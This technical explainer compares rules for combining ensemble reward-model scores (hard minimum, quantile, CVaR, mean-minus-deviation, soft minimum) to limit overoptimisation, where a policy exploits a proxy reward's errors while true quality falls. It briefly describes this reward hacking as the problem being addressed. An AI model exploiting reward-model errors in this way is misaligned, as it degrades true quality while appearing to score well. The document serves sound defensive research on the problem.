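# Choosing an aggregation rule for ensemble-based objectives: minimum, quantile, CVaR or mean-minus-deviation

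## What is an ensemble-based objective, and what are the candidate rules?

An ensemble-based objective evaluates each option with several models instead of one. An option may be a single action or a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Each model is a member of the ensemble and gives the option a score, where higher is better. An aggregation rule combines these scores into one, and an optimiser searches for the option with the highest combined score. In language model training, the members are usually reward models, neural networks that learn from human judgements to predict how good a response is. Elsewhere they may be simulations of a robot's surroundings or scenarios for the value of an investment portfolio. Several of the aggregation rules come from financial risk measurement.

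### Why one scorer is not enough

An option can score highly because it is good or because its score is too high for its quality, and a search for high scores finds both kinds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through the simplest case, in which the score is the true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, an option that scores x points above average has an expected quality only x · V/(V + W) points above average, where V is the variance of quality and W is the variance of the noise. With equal variances, half of any apparent gain is, on average, noise. Optimisation still helps in this model because a higher score always means a higher expected quality.

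Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimised a language model against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd). Here α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy's outputs have moved from the original ones. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. Optimising past the peak is overoptimisation, in which the policy raises the proxy score by exploiting the proxy's errors while true quality falls. Well-behaved independent noise cannot produce such a fall, so the proxies' errors must have had some other form.

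Collecting more data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 training comparisons. The highest achievable gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that increases by only about 40 per cent when the number of comparisons rises five-hundredfold from 600 to 300,000.

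Another approach is to use an ensemble. Different models make different mistakes, so a response that scores well with all of them is less likely to owe its score to one model's error. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. The models' accuracy on held-out data was nearly the same, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less in most cases. Yet on summarisation and dialogue, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. The training data had not determined the ranking among the top responses, which are the ones an optimiser selects.

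The benefit of averaging depends on how independent the members' errors are. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from the standard formula for the variance of the mean's error, V(1/N + ρ(N − 1)/N), where N is the number of members, V is the variance of each member's error and ρ is the average correlation between errors. Five members with uncorrelated errors cut the variance to 20 per cent of V. At a correlation of 0.5 they cut it only to 60 per cent, and adding more members never brings it below 50 per cent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a matching result for the trained policy. If the members are unbiased, the policy's true reward approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√N, but if they share a bias, training converges on the policy that suits the biased average.

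If every member overrates an option by the same amount h, the differences between members do not change, and each of the rules defined below returns a combined score that is too high by h. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect such a shared error from the members' scores without an outside measure of quality or some further assumption.

### Two kinds of ensemble

In one kind of ensemble, all members estimate the same quantity. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. If four of the models score a response at about 8 and the fifth scores it at 0, they cannot all be right, and the four high scores are some evidence that the fifth is wrong.

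In the other kind, each member measures a distinct requirement, and the option has to meet all of them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, combined one reward model for helpfulness with another for harmlessness. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria that a judge model scores one by one. A high score on one requirement doesn't suggest that a low score on another is wrong, because a response can be both very helpful and harmful.

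Adding up the scores suits this second kind badly, because a high score on one property makes up for a low score on another. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one response has a 0.9 chance of beating a reference response on each of two properties, while a second response has a 0.45 chance on one and 0.99 on the other. Reward models of the usual type express these chances as log-odds, which add up to 4.39 for both responses. If the two judgements are independent, though, the chance of beating the reference on both properties is 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second. Wang and colleagues therefore add the logarithms of the chances, which amounts to multiplying the chances.

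The rules below apply to either kind of ensemble, but the reasons for choosing each rule depend on the kind. When members measure distinct requirements, the lowest score reflects a real defect, so the decision-maker wants a rule that takes it into account. The lowest score may just be the least accurate estimate when all members estimate the same quantity.

### The rules

The N scores of one option are s1, …, sN, and s(1) ≤ s(2) ≤ … ≤ s(N) are the same scores in ascending order.

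The mean is m = (s1 + … + sN)/N. It is not a conservative rule because, as Coste and colleagues note, an optimiser can still exploit a single member that overrates an option while the others are accurate.

The hard minimum is s(1), the lowest score from any member. Coste and colleagues call it worst-case optimisation. It is attractive because the combined score overrates an option only if every member does, and because it has no parameter to tune.

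The quantile rule returns s(k), the k-th lowest score, for some fixed k. When N is odd, k = (N + 1)/2 gives the median. In finance, the same statistic with its sign reversed is called value at risk. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) objected in *Expected Shortfall* that it gives the smallest loss among the worst cases and ignores how serious the others are, so portfolios with equal value at risk can carry very different dangers.

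Their alternative was expected shortfall, now more often called conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the worst fraction α of the scores. When αN is a whole number w, CVaR is (s(1) + … + s(w))/w. Otherwise, Acerbi and Tasche round αN down, while the estimator in *Risk measures and Margining control* (2016) gives the borderline score a partial weight. With five members and α = 0.3, αN is 1.5, and the combined score under partial weighting is (s(1) + 0.5 · s(2))/1.5.

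Mean-minus-deviation is m − λ · sd, where λ ≥ 0 sets the size of the penalty. Here sd is the standard deviation across members, √(((s1 − m)² + … + (sN − m)²)/N). Eisenstein and colleagues used this rule with λ = 1. Coste and colleagues used the variance version, m − λ · sd², which they call "uncertainty-weighted optimisation", with λ = 0.5 in their main best-of-n experiments. Both versions penalise disagreement whether a member scores above or below the mean.

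The soft minimum is −(1/k) · log((exp(−k·s1) + … + exp(−k·sN))/N), where k is no longer a rank but a positive number that sets the sharpness of the rule. It is close to the mean for small k and close to the hard minimum for large k. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), derive it from an imagined adversary who can lower the average by moving weight from high-scoring members to low-scoring ones, but incurs a penalty for departing from equal weights. The soft minimum is the lowest sum of weighted average and penalty that the adversary can reach, and a larger k reduces the penalty for a given departure.

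### One example

Suppose five members score three options. Option A gets 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5. Option B gets 9, 8, 8, 7 and 0, so four members rate it well above A and one rates it far below. Option C gets 5, 5, 5, 5 and 15.

| Rule | Formula here | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | m | 5 | 6.4 | 7 | C |
| Hard minimum | s(1) | 5 | 0 | 5 | A and C |
| Quantile rule, second-lowest score | s(2) | 5 | 7 | 5 | B |
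| CVaR, worst 40% | (s(1) + s(2))/2 | 5 | 3.5 | 5 | A and C |
| Mean-minus-deviation, λ = 1 | m − sd | 5 | 3.14 | 3 | A |
| Mean-minus-variance, λ = 1 | m − sd² | 5 | −4.24 | −9 | A |
| Soft minimum, k = 1 | −log of the average of exp(−s) | 5 | 1.61 | 5.22 | C |

Each of the three options ranks first under at least one rule. Option A gets the same combined score under every rule, because its members agree and all the rules then return the common value. Taking the second-lowest score ignores B's zero, whereas CVaR averages it with the 7 above it. In the soft minimum for B, the zero contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum and the other four scores together contribute less than 0.002, so the result is almost exactly log 5, or 1.61. Because of how they treat one outlying score, the two rules that penalize disagreement rank C below A even though no member scores C lower than A.

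A rule's caution can be measured as the mean score minus the rule's combined score. For option B, this is 6.4 points for the hard minimum and 2.9 for CVaR. It is −0.6 for the second-lowest score, which is above the mean for this option.

### Why the scores need a common scale and zero point

This arithmetic assumes that a 5 from one member means the same as a 5 from another. Suppose the scores above are listed in member order, so the fifth member gives A 5, B 0 and C 15. Adding 10 to each of that member's scores changes neither its ranking of the options nor the gaps between its scores. B then has 9, 8, 8, 7 and 10, A has four 5s and a 15, and C has four 5s and a 25. C still has the highest mean, because all three means rise by 2, but B now ranks first under every other rule in the table.

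Reward models have this looseness. Most learn from pairs of responses under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response y₂ to response y₁ for a prompt x depends only on the difference r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁). Adding any constant C(x) to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change these differences, so it doesn't change the fit to the data. Two equally good reward models can therefore have different constants, and the constants can vary from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that minima and medians across such models are meaningless.

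Their remedy is an extra term in training. Written as a loss to minimise, the objective becomes

−log p(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) + η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

averaged over the training pairs, where y⁺ is the response that people preferred, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and η = 0.01. The first part depends only on the difference between the two scores. The second is smallest when they lie symmetrically around zero. Together they pull each member's zero point for a prompt towards the middle of the responses in the training data. Models that learn from labels on single responses, such as "factual" or "not factual", have no free constant and need no such term.

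Other work sets the zero point after training. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model so that the original policy's average score was 0. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes each member's score, subtracts that member's average over recorded responses to the same prompt, and then takes the minimum across members. *DARC* (2026) also divides by the standard deviation of the member's scores for that prompt, which gives the members a common unit but requires all the candidate responses in advance. Making these adjustments once for the whole dataset is not enough, since Afrin and Shihab show that offsets for particular prompts can remain and inflate the measured disagreement.

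Under some rules, changing the unit of the scores can change the winner, even when all members share that unit. If every score in the example is divided by ten and λ stays at 1, mean-minus-variance gives A 0.50, B 0.53 and C 0.54, so the winner changes from A to C. This happens because the variance shrinks a hundredfold while the mean shrinks only tenfold. The soft minimum with a fixed k depends on the unit in a similar way. The minimum, the quantile rule, CVaR and mean-minus-deviation keep their rankings.

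Every method of rescaling has drawbacks. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) lists the usual ones: ranks discard the size of differences, rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 is sensitive to outliers, and standardising with precomputed averages may fail when the data change. Equalising the members can even make the ranking worse. Fan and colleagues used the true labels to give every rubric criterion the same average gap between responses that met it and responses that did not. With one judge model and dataset, the share of response groups in perfect order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion.

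The choice of zero can change which option the hard minimum selects. If we measure each member's scores from its own score for option B, B gets 0 from all five members, the lowest scores for A and C are both −4, and the hard minimum selects B. If we measure from C instead, the lowest scores are −10 for A and −15 for B, and the hard minimum selects C. The option used as the zero loses only to an alternative that every member scores higher. The mean puts C first whichever option is the zero. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which plans for the worst case over a sample of possible reward functions, compared several reference points in its navigation tests, including the robot's starting state, and did best with the average behaviour from the training environment. It attributes this to the similarity between training and test, and suggests that the right reference will vary with the situation.

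## How are the rules related to one another?

Most of the rules are versions of one calculation. An adversary sees the members' scores for an option and chooses weights that add up to 1, making the weighted average w1·s1 + … + wN·sN as low as possible. If every weight must be 1/N, the result is the mean. The other rules of this type let the adversary vary the weights, within different limits.

Financial mathematics has a general theorem of this form for coherent risk measures. These measures have four properties, which Tasche (2002) sets out for losses in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*. Restated for scores, the first is that raising a member's score never lowers the combined score. The second is that adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the combined score, and the third is that multiplying every score by a positive number multiplies the combined score by that number.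 The fourth is that if we add two options' scores member by member, the combined score of the sum is at least the sum of the two combined scores. According to the theorem, whose finite form *Shortfall Deviation Risk* (2015) credits to Artzner and colleagues (1999), every coherent measure that meets a continuity condition is the worst expected result over some set of probability distributions. For an ensemble, a probability distribution is a list of non-negative weights, one per member, and the set contains the lists that the adversary may use.

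### What the adversary may do under each rule

Under the hard minimum, the adversary may choose any weights that are not negative, and puts all the weight on the lowest-scoring member.

CVaR adds a cap of 1/(αN) on each weight. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) uses the same idea to generate unfavourable simulated experience for training an agent, limiting the changes so that no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as probable as it was. With five members and α = 0.4, the cap is 0.5, so the adversary splits the weight equally between the two lowest scores. With α = 0.3, the cap is 2/3, so the lowest score gets 2/3 of the weight and the next one, the borderline score, gets the remaining 1/3. If α is 1/N or less, the cap has no effect and CVaR equals the hard minimum.

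The soft minimum has no cap, but it adds a penalty to the weighted average. The penalty is 1/k times the KL divergence from equal weights, which is w1·log(N·w1) + … + wN·log(N·wN). The adversary minimises the sum of the average and the penalty by making each weight proportional to exp(−k·si), where si is that member's score. Substituting these weights into the sum gives the soft minimum formula. For option B, with scores of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 0, and k = 1, the adversary puts 99.8 per cent of the weight on the zero. The weighted average is 0.01 and the penalty is 1.59, which gives a combined score of 1.61 after rounding.

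Mean-minus-deviation limits the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the chosen weights and equal weights. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, give a short derivation for losses, and the version for scores is nearly the same. Write each weight as wi = 1/N + ui. The weights add up to 1, so the ui add up to 0, and the weighted average equals

m + u1·(s1 − m) + … + uN·(sN − m).

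By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the part after m cannot be lower than minus the length of the list of ui times the length of the list of deviations si − m. The second length is √N · sd. If the first may be at most λ/√N, the lowest possible weighted average is therefore m − λ · sd, and the adversary reaches it with the weights

wi = (1/N) · (1 − λ·(si − m)/sd).

In this derivation, a member gets a negative weight if its score is more than sd/λ above the mean. In option C, with four 5s and a 15, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 4. At λ = 1, each 5 gets a weight of 0.3 and the 15 gets −0.2, so the combined score is 6 − 3 = 3, which is below the lowest member's score. When a member's weight is negative, the combined score also falls as that member's score rises.

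The variance version replaces the limit with a penalty equal to N/(4λ) times the squared distance from equal weights. The weights become (1/N) · (1 − 2λ·(si − m)), which can again be negative.

| Rule | What the adversary may do | Weights on B's scores of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Nothing | 0.2 each |
| Hard minimum | Choose any non-negative weights | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| CVaR, worst 40% | Choose non-negative weights up to 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
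| Soft minimum, k = 1 | Choose any non-negative weights, for a KL charge | 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0003, 0.0009, 0.998 |
| Mean-minus-deviation, λ = 1 | Move a limited distance, with negative weights allowed | 0.04, 0.10, 0.10, 0.16, 0.59 |
| Mean-minus-variance, λ = 1 | Move any distance for a charge, with negative weights allowed | −0.84, −0.44, −0.44, −0.04, 2.76 |

Forbidding negative weights turns the last two rules into closely related ones that never give a result below the lowest score. Under the distance limit with λ = 1, option B keeps its combined score of 3.14, because none of its weights was negative, while C rises from 3 to 5. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) notes that the restricted form is coherent and penalises only the downside, whereas the plain variance penalty is not coherent. For the variance version, *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications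 to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a repair that other economists proposed in 2009. It has the same effect as capping high scores at a certain level before applying the rule. With λ = 1, it gives B a score of 1 instead of −4.24 and C a score of 5.06 instead of −9.

Another repair changes the measure of spread. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) covers a one-sided deviation, which counts only the members on the unfavourable side of the mean, and shows that this keeps the weights non-negative for any λ up to 1. At λ = 1 this rule gives B 3.54 and C 5.21. Han, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*, keep the usual deviations but transform them before combining them with the mean.

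### The same family without an adversary

Most of these rules can also be written as the maximum, over all target scores c, of c minus the average of a penalty ℓ(c − si) across members. Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026) study this class in terms of losses in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*. If the penalty is the shortfall below the target divided by α, with no penalty for exceeding the target, the result is CVaR. An exponential penalty, (exp(k·x) − 1)/k for a shortfall of x, gives the soft minimum. The quadratic penalty x + λx² gives mean-minus-variance. An infinite penalty for any shortfall gives the hard minimum, because the target then cannot exceed the lowest score.

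The quadratic penalty is the exception because a member that exceeds the target by x changes the combined score by (x − λx²)/N, which is a gain for small x but a loss once x is greater than 1/λ. This loss is the source of the negative weights. When the penalty never decreases as the shortfall grows, the rule has an adversary that chooses non-negative weights and is penalized using a divergence from equal weights, such as the KL divergence.

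### Why the quantile rule is different

For CVaR, the best target is the quantile. With B's scores and α = 0.4, a target of 7 has an average penalty of (7/5)/0.4 = 3.5, which leaves a combined score of 7 − 3.5 = 3.5, and no other target does better. The quantile rule would return the 7, but it doesn't belong to the family.

The quantile rule cannot be built from an adversary of this kind because it is not concave. When two options' scores are averaged member by member, a concave rule gives the result at least the average of the two options' combined scores. Every rule built from such an adversary does this, because the adversary has to use one set of weights for both options and so cannot push the result below what separate adversaries would achieve on average. For a case where the quantile rule gives less, suppose five members score one option 0, 7, 7, 7 and 7 and another 7, 0, 7, 7 and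 7. The second-lowest score is 7 for both options, but the averaged scores are 3.5, 3.5, 7, 7 and 7, so their second-lowest is 3.5. The rule ignores the single low score in each option, but averaging produces two moderately low scores, and the rule ignores only one of them.

Tasche gives an example with two independent investments that have the same distribution of profits and losses. At the 99 per cent level, the value at risk is 98 for each but about 203 for the two together, which is more than the sum of 196. Blier-Wong and colleagues reach a related result with an axiom about fairness. Two institutions with the same risk measure toss a coin to decide which of them takes which of two losses, and they may agree beforehand on a payment that depends on the result. The axiom requires that some such payment can remove the extra risk created by the coin toss. Expected shortfall satisfies this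 axiom, but value at risk does not.

The quantile rule can be described as a game, but with an extra move. For each option, the decision-maker first discards k − 1 members, and the adversary then puts all the weight on the lowest of the rest. The decision-maker's best move is to discard the members with the k − 1 lowest scores, which leaves s(k) as the lowest remaining score. The argument for concavity fails because the decision-maker can discard different members for different options.

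CVaR is the rule in the family closest to the quantile on the cautious side. Tasche reports that expected shortfall is the smallest coherent risk measure that depends only on the distribution of outcomes and is never below value at risk. The example with the zeros and sevens shows why. A concave rule that treats all members alike must rate the two original options equally and the averaged scores at least as high. If the rule also never exceeds the second-lowest score, it can give the averaged scores at most 3.5, so neither original option can get more than 3.5. CVaR for the worst 40 per cent gives each original option exactly 3.5.

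### From the adversary to mean-minus-variance

Hahami and colleagues apply the KL adversary to language model training. The usual objective is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence of the policy from a reference policy, normally the model before this stage of training. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Hahami and colleagues use a distribution p of possible rewards, such as the scores of an ensemble, instead of a single reward, and look for the one number that should replace r.

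Their adversary may replace p with another distribution Q, at a charge of β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The result is −β · log E[exp(−r/β)], where E is the average under p, which is the soft minimum with k = 1/β. For small departures from certainty, it expands into

μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − κ₄/(24β³) + …

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the rewards. The quantity κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when the outliers are mostly low. The quantity κ₄ is the average fourth power of that deviation, minus 3σ⁴. It is zero for a normal distribution.

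The soft minimum approaches the mean for large β because every term in the expansion after μ goes to zero. As β shrinks towards zero, so does the adversary's penalty for moving all the weight to the lowest score, which leaves the hard minimum. If the rewards are normally distributed, all terms after the variance are exactly zero, so the result is mean-minus-variance with λ = 1/(2β).

Option B's distribution is far from normal, so the approximation works only when β is large. At β = 10, the soft minimum is 5.79 and mean-minus-variance is 5.87. At β = 0.5, which corresponds to λ = 1, the soft minimum is 0.80 and mean-minus-variance is −4.24. Adding the κ₃ term makes the approximation worse, since that term alone is about −31. The general pattern is well known in robust optimisation. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes a theorem that an adversary with a small divergence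 limit has, to leading order, the same effect as a penalty on variance.

Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic formula, β · log E[exp(r/β)], by treating exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is good and averaging it over p. Under this formula, uncertainty raises the score. Tasdighi, Werge and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Pessimism and Optimism Dynamics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, both penalize and reward uncertainty in one algorithm. An agent can use the cautious version to learn how good its actions are and the optimistic version to choose which actions to try.

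Hahami and colleagues derive their advice from the expansion. They consider the mean sufficient when β is large, and the hard minimum appropriate when the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong. For heavy-tailed rewards, where the exponential average is unstable, they suggest CVaR. Mean-minus-variance suits roughly normal rewards, and they recommend it as the default for small ensembles because κ₃ and κ₄ are hard to estimate from only a few members.

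Some of this advice is less well supported than the mathematics behind it. Whether β counts as large depends on the spread of the scores, since the variance term is σ²/(2β). Hahami and colleagues infer that real ensembles are fairly symmetric because mean-minus-variance succeeded in earlier experiments, but they do not measure the distributions. The variance is also hard to estimate, and they calculate that its relative error with five members is about 71 per cent. In their example, eight of ten members rate a suspect response highly and two rate it low. When β is small, the rule they recommend as a default gives this response a combined score lower than any of the ten individual scores.

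### What tying the two coefficients assumes

The formula λ = 1/(2β) leaves no parameter to tune only because the same β weights two penalties, one for moving the policy away from the reference and one for the adversary moving Q away from p. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two weights need not be equal and say they tie them for simplicity.

Tying λ to β assumes that a designer who lets the policy move further also wants more caution about the rewards, at a fixed rate. More caution is reasonable, because reward models have usually been trained on little data about responses far from the reference, but the exact rate has no such justification. In the formula for the best policy, the exponent is μ/β − σ²/(2β²), so halving β doubles the weight on the mean and quadruples the weight on the variance. A designer who lowers β only to let the policy learn more would get this extra caution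 too. Best-of-n sampling has no KL coefficient, so the formula gives no value for λ in that case.

Used alone, each ensemble member would multiply a response's reference probability by its own factor, exp(si/β), before rescaling. With tied coefficients, the soft minimum multiplies the probability by the harmonic mean of these factors, the ordinary mean by their geometric mean, and the optimistic formula by their arithmetic mean.

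### When the combined score is below every member's

With two members, the hard minimum equals mean-minus-deviation with a weight of 1 on the deviation. Each score is half the gap between them away from the mean m, so the population standard deviation sd is also half the gap, and the lower score is m − sd. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) uses this identity in reinforcement learning, where many algorithms train two critics, networks that predict the future reward of an action, and rely on the lower prediction to limit overestimation. The paper writes the minimum as m − λ · sd with λ = 1, then changes λ to vary the degree of caution.

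The coefficient depends on how one defines the standard deviation. Tasdighi and colleagues divide the sum of squares by N − 1 instead of N, so the minimum corresponds to λ = 1/√2, or about 0.71. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the absolute gaps between pairs of critics instead of the standard deviation, which makes the coefficient 0.5.

With more members there is no such identity, but by Samuelson's inequality no score can be more than √(N − 1) population standard deviations from the mean. *Some central moments inequalities with applications* (Verma and Kumar, 2025) generalises this result. To see why it holds, suppose one score is a distance d below the mean. The deviations of the other scores must then sum to d, and their squares have the smallest total, d²/(N − 1), when these deviations are equal. The sum of all squared deviations,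 N · sd², is therefore at least d² + d²/(N − 1), so d ≤ √(N − 1) · sd. For five members the limit is 2 standard deviations, and B's zero, at 1.96, is close to it.

The inequality gives two thresholds for λ in mean-minus-deviation:

- If λ is greater than √(N − 1), the combined score is below every member's score whenever the members disagree at all.
- If λ is at most 1/√(N − 1), the combined score is never below the lowest member's. No score can be far enough above the mean to get a negative weight.

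Between the thresholds, whether the combined score stays above the lowest member's depends on the scores. For five members, the thresholds are 2 and 0.5. At λ = 1, the combined score stays above the lowest member's for B but not for C. For two members, both thresholds are 1, and the rule equals the minimum at λ = 1.

The variance version has no λ that is safe for every option, because λ · sd² equals a deviation penalty with coefficient λ · sd, which grows with disagreement. Option B has a standard deviation of 3.26, so at λ = 1 the coefficient is 3.26, well above the upper threshold of 2. B's combined score is then 6.4 − 10.64 = −4.24, although no member scores it below 0. At λ = 0.5, the setting Coste and colleagues use, B gets 1.08 and stays above its lowest score, but C gets −1, six points below its lowest score.

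Whether such a result is a mistake depends on what the members represent. If they are the only models under consideration, then, as Hahami and colleagues note, no distribution over their scores could have an average that low. If they are a small sample from a wider range of plausible models, the true score could be lower than all of theirs, and a normal distribution fitted to the sample allows for this. The second view gives some support to a low score for B, which one member already rates at 0. A low score is harder to defend for C, where the only disagreement comes from one member's unusually high score.

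## How does caution grow as members are added?

Under some rules, the number of members trained changes the level of caution. To isolate this effect, suppose that the members' scores for an option are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In this section, caution is the gap between μ and the expected combined score, in units of σ. Adding a member leaves the expected mean score at μ, so any change in caution comes from the rule.

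### The expected minimum

The lowest score is above x only if all N scores are. If F(x) is the probability that a single score is at most x, this happens with probability (1 − F(x))^N. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020), a paper on agents that learn from the lowest of several value estimates, gives the resulting density of the minimum as N·f(x)·(1 − F(x))^(N−1), where f is the density of a single score. Shifting or stretching a normal distribution shifts or stretches its minimum in the same way, so the expected minimum has the form

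μ − c(N)·σ,

where c(N) depends only on the number of members. For two members c(N) is 1/√π, or 0.56. Numerical integration gives 1.16 for 5 members, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.04 for 500.

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use an approximation by the statistician Royston:

c(N) ≈ Φ⁻¹((N − π/8)/(N − π/4 + 1)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The approximation gives 1.19 for 5 members, which is slightly too high, and is within 0.01 of the exact value for 100 and 500 members.

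For large N, c(N) grows roughly as √(2 ln N). *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) gives the same rate. According to *Extremum statistics*, the typical extreme of a sample lies where the expected number of still more extreme draws is a fixed constant, about one. The chance that a normal score falls more than x standard deviations below the mean shrinks mainly as exp(−x²/2), and setting N·exp(−x²/2) equal to 1 gives x = √(2 ln N). This formula estimates c(N) poorly at practical sizes (it gives 1.79 for 5 members and 3.53 for 500), but it shows why the growth is so slow. Going from 5 members to 100 adds 1.35 standard deviations of caution, and going from 100 to 500 adds only 0.53. Raising c(N) to 4 would take more than 18,000 members.

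### The minimum means something different at each size

If we replace each score s by its quantile F(s), the N results divide the interval from 0 to 1 into N + 1 gaps of equal expected length, so the lowest score is on average at the 1/(N + 1) quantile. That is the 17 per cent quantile for 5 members, 9 per cent for 10, 1 per cent for 100 and 0.2 per cent for 500. The minimum of five members is therefore a moderately pessimistic score, while the minimum of 500 is so pessimistic that only about one model in 500 would score as low.

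Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, describe the same effect as a change of weights. They study offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data and cannot try out actions. At each step their method draws N models of the environment and uses the k-th lowest of the resulting values. On average, this gives the same value as drawing one model from a reweighted distribution, which multiplies the original probability of a model at quantile F by a factor proportional to F^(k−1)·(1 − F)^(N−k). For the minimum, k is 1 and the factor is N·(1 − F)^(N−1), so a model at the median keeps 31 per cent of its original weight when N is 5 and 2 per cent when N is 10.

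Adding members can change which option wins. Suppose one option's scores have mean 6 and standard deviation 1, and another's have mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5. With 10 members, the expected minimum is 4.46 for the first option and 4.23 for the second. With 100 members, it is 3.49 and 3.75, so the second option ranks higher even though the score distributions are the same. The ranking switches at about 27 members, where c(N) passes 2. If both options had the same spread, taking the minimum would lower both expected scores by the same amount, and adding members would not change their order on average.

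A quantile rule with a fixed rank k has the same problem. Guo and colleagues prove that the estimated value falls as N grows with k fixed, and rises as k grows with N fixed. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, prove a similar result for a softer rule, which averages the lowest k of N values and gives the lower ones more weight. They also varied N and k for three simulated robots in D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert policy. With k at 5, raising N from 5 to 12 lowered the score from 119.9 to 112.6 on Hopper and from 113.9 to 106.4 on HalfCheetah. With N at 10, raising k from 4 to 8 raised the HalfCheetah score from 95.5 to 111.2.

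The theorem covers only the estimated value, so it does not imply that real performance must fall as N grows. On these datasets, which mix expert and mediocre behaviour, the extra caution was evidently more than the agent needed. The decline was not perfectly regular, since performance on HalfCheetah improved slightly between 6 and 8 models.

### Rules that settle

If a rule uses a fixed fraction of the members instead of a fixed rank, its caution approaches a limit.

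| Rule | 5 members | 10 members | 100 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard minimum | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.51 | None |
| Quantile rule, k = N/5 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 1.16 | 1.27 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Mean-minus-deviation, λ = 1 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1 |

The limits follow from formulas for the normal distribution that *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) gives for costs. For scores, the α quantile lies −Φ⁻¹(α) standard deviations below the mean, and CVaR lies φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α standard deviations below the mean, where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. For α = 0.2, these distances are 0.84 and 0.280/0.2 = 1.40.

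With five members, the worst fifth is a single score, so the quantile rule and CVaR both equal the minimum. As members are added, the quantile rule becomes less cautious and CVaR becomes more cautious. The quantile rule uses the kth lowest of N scores, which on average lies at the k/(N + 1) quantile, and this rises from 17 per cent towards 20 as the ensemble grows. CVaR averages all the scores in the worst fifth, and their average position falls from the 17 per cent quantile with five members to 14 per cent with ten, and towards 10 per cent in a large ensemble. Guo and colleagues also let the rank grow with the ensemble, using k = δ(N − 1) + 1, so their quantile rule converges to the δ quantile.

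Mean-minus-deviation stays near λ at every size, but in small ensembles the standard deviation across members is biased low and noisy. With N as the divisor, it is on average only 0.84σ for five members. It typically differs from its own average by about 36 per cent with five members, 24 per cent with ten and 7 per cent with a hundred. *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2021) removes the bias by penalising the average absolute gap between pairs of critics. The expected gap is the same for any number of critics from two upwards, and extra critics only reduce the noise. For normal scores the gap averages 1.13σ, so the weight of 0.5 that reproduces the two-critic minimum gives an expected penalty of 0.56σ.

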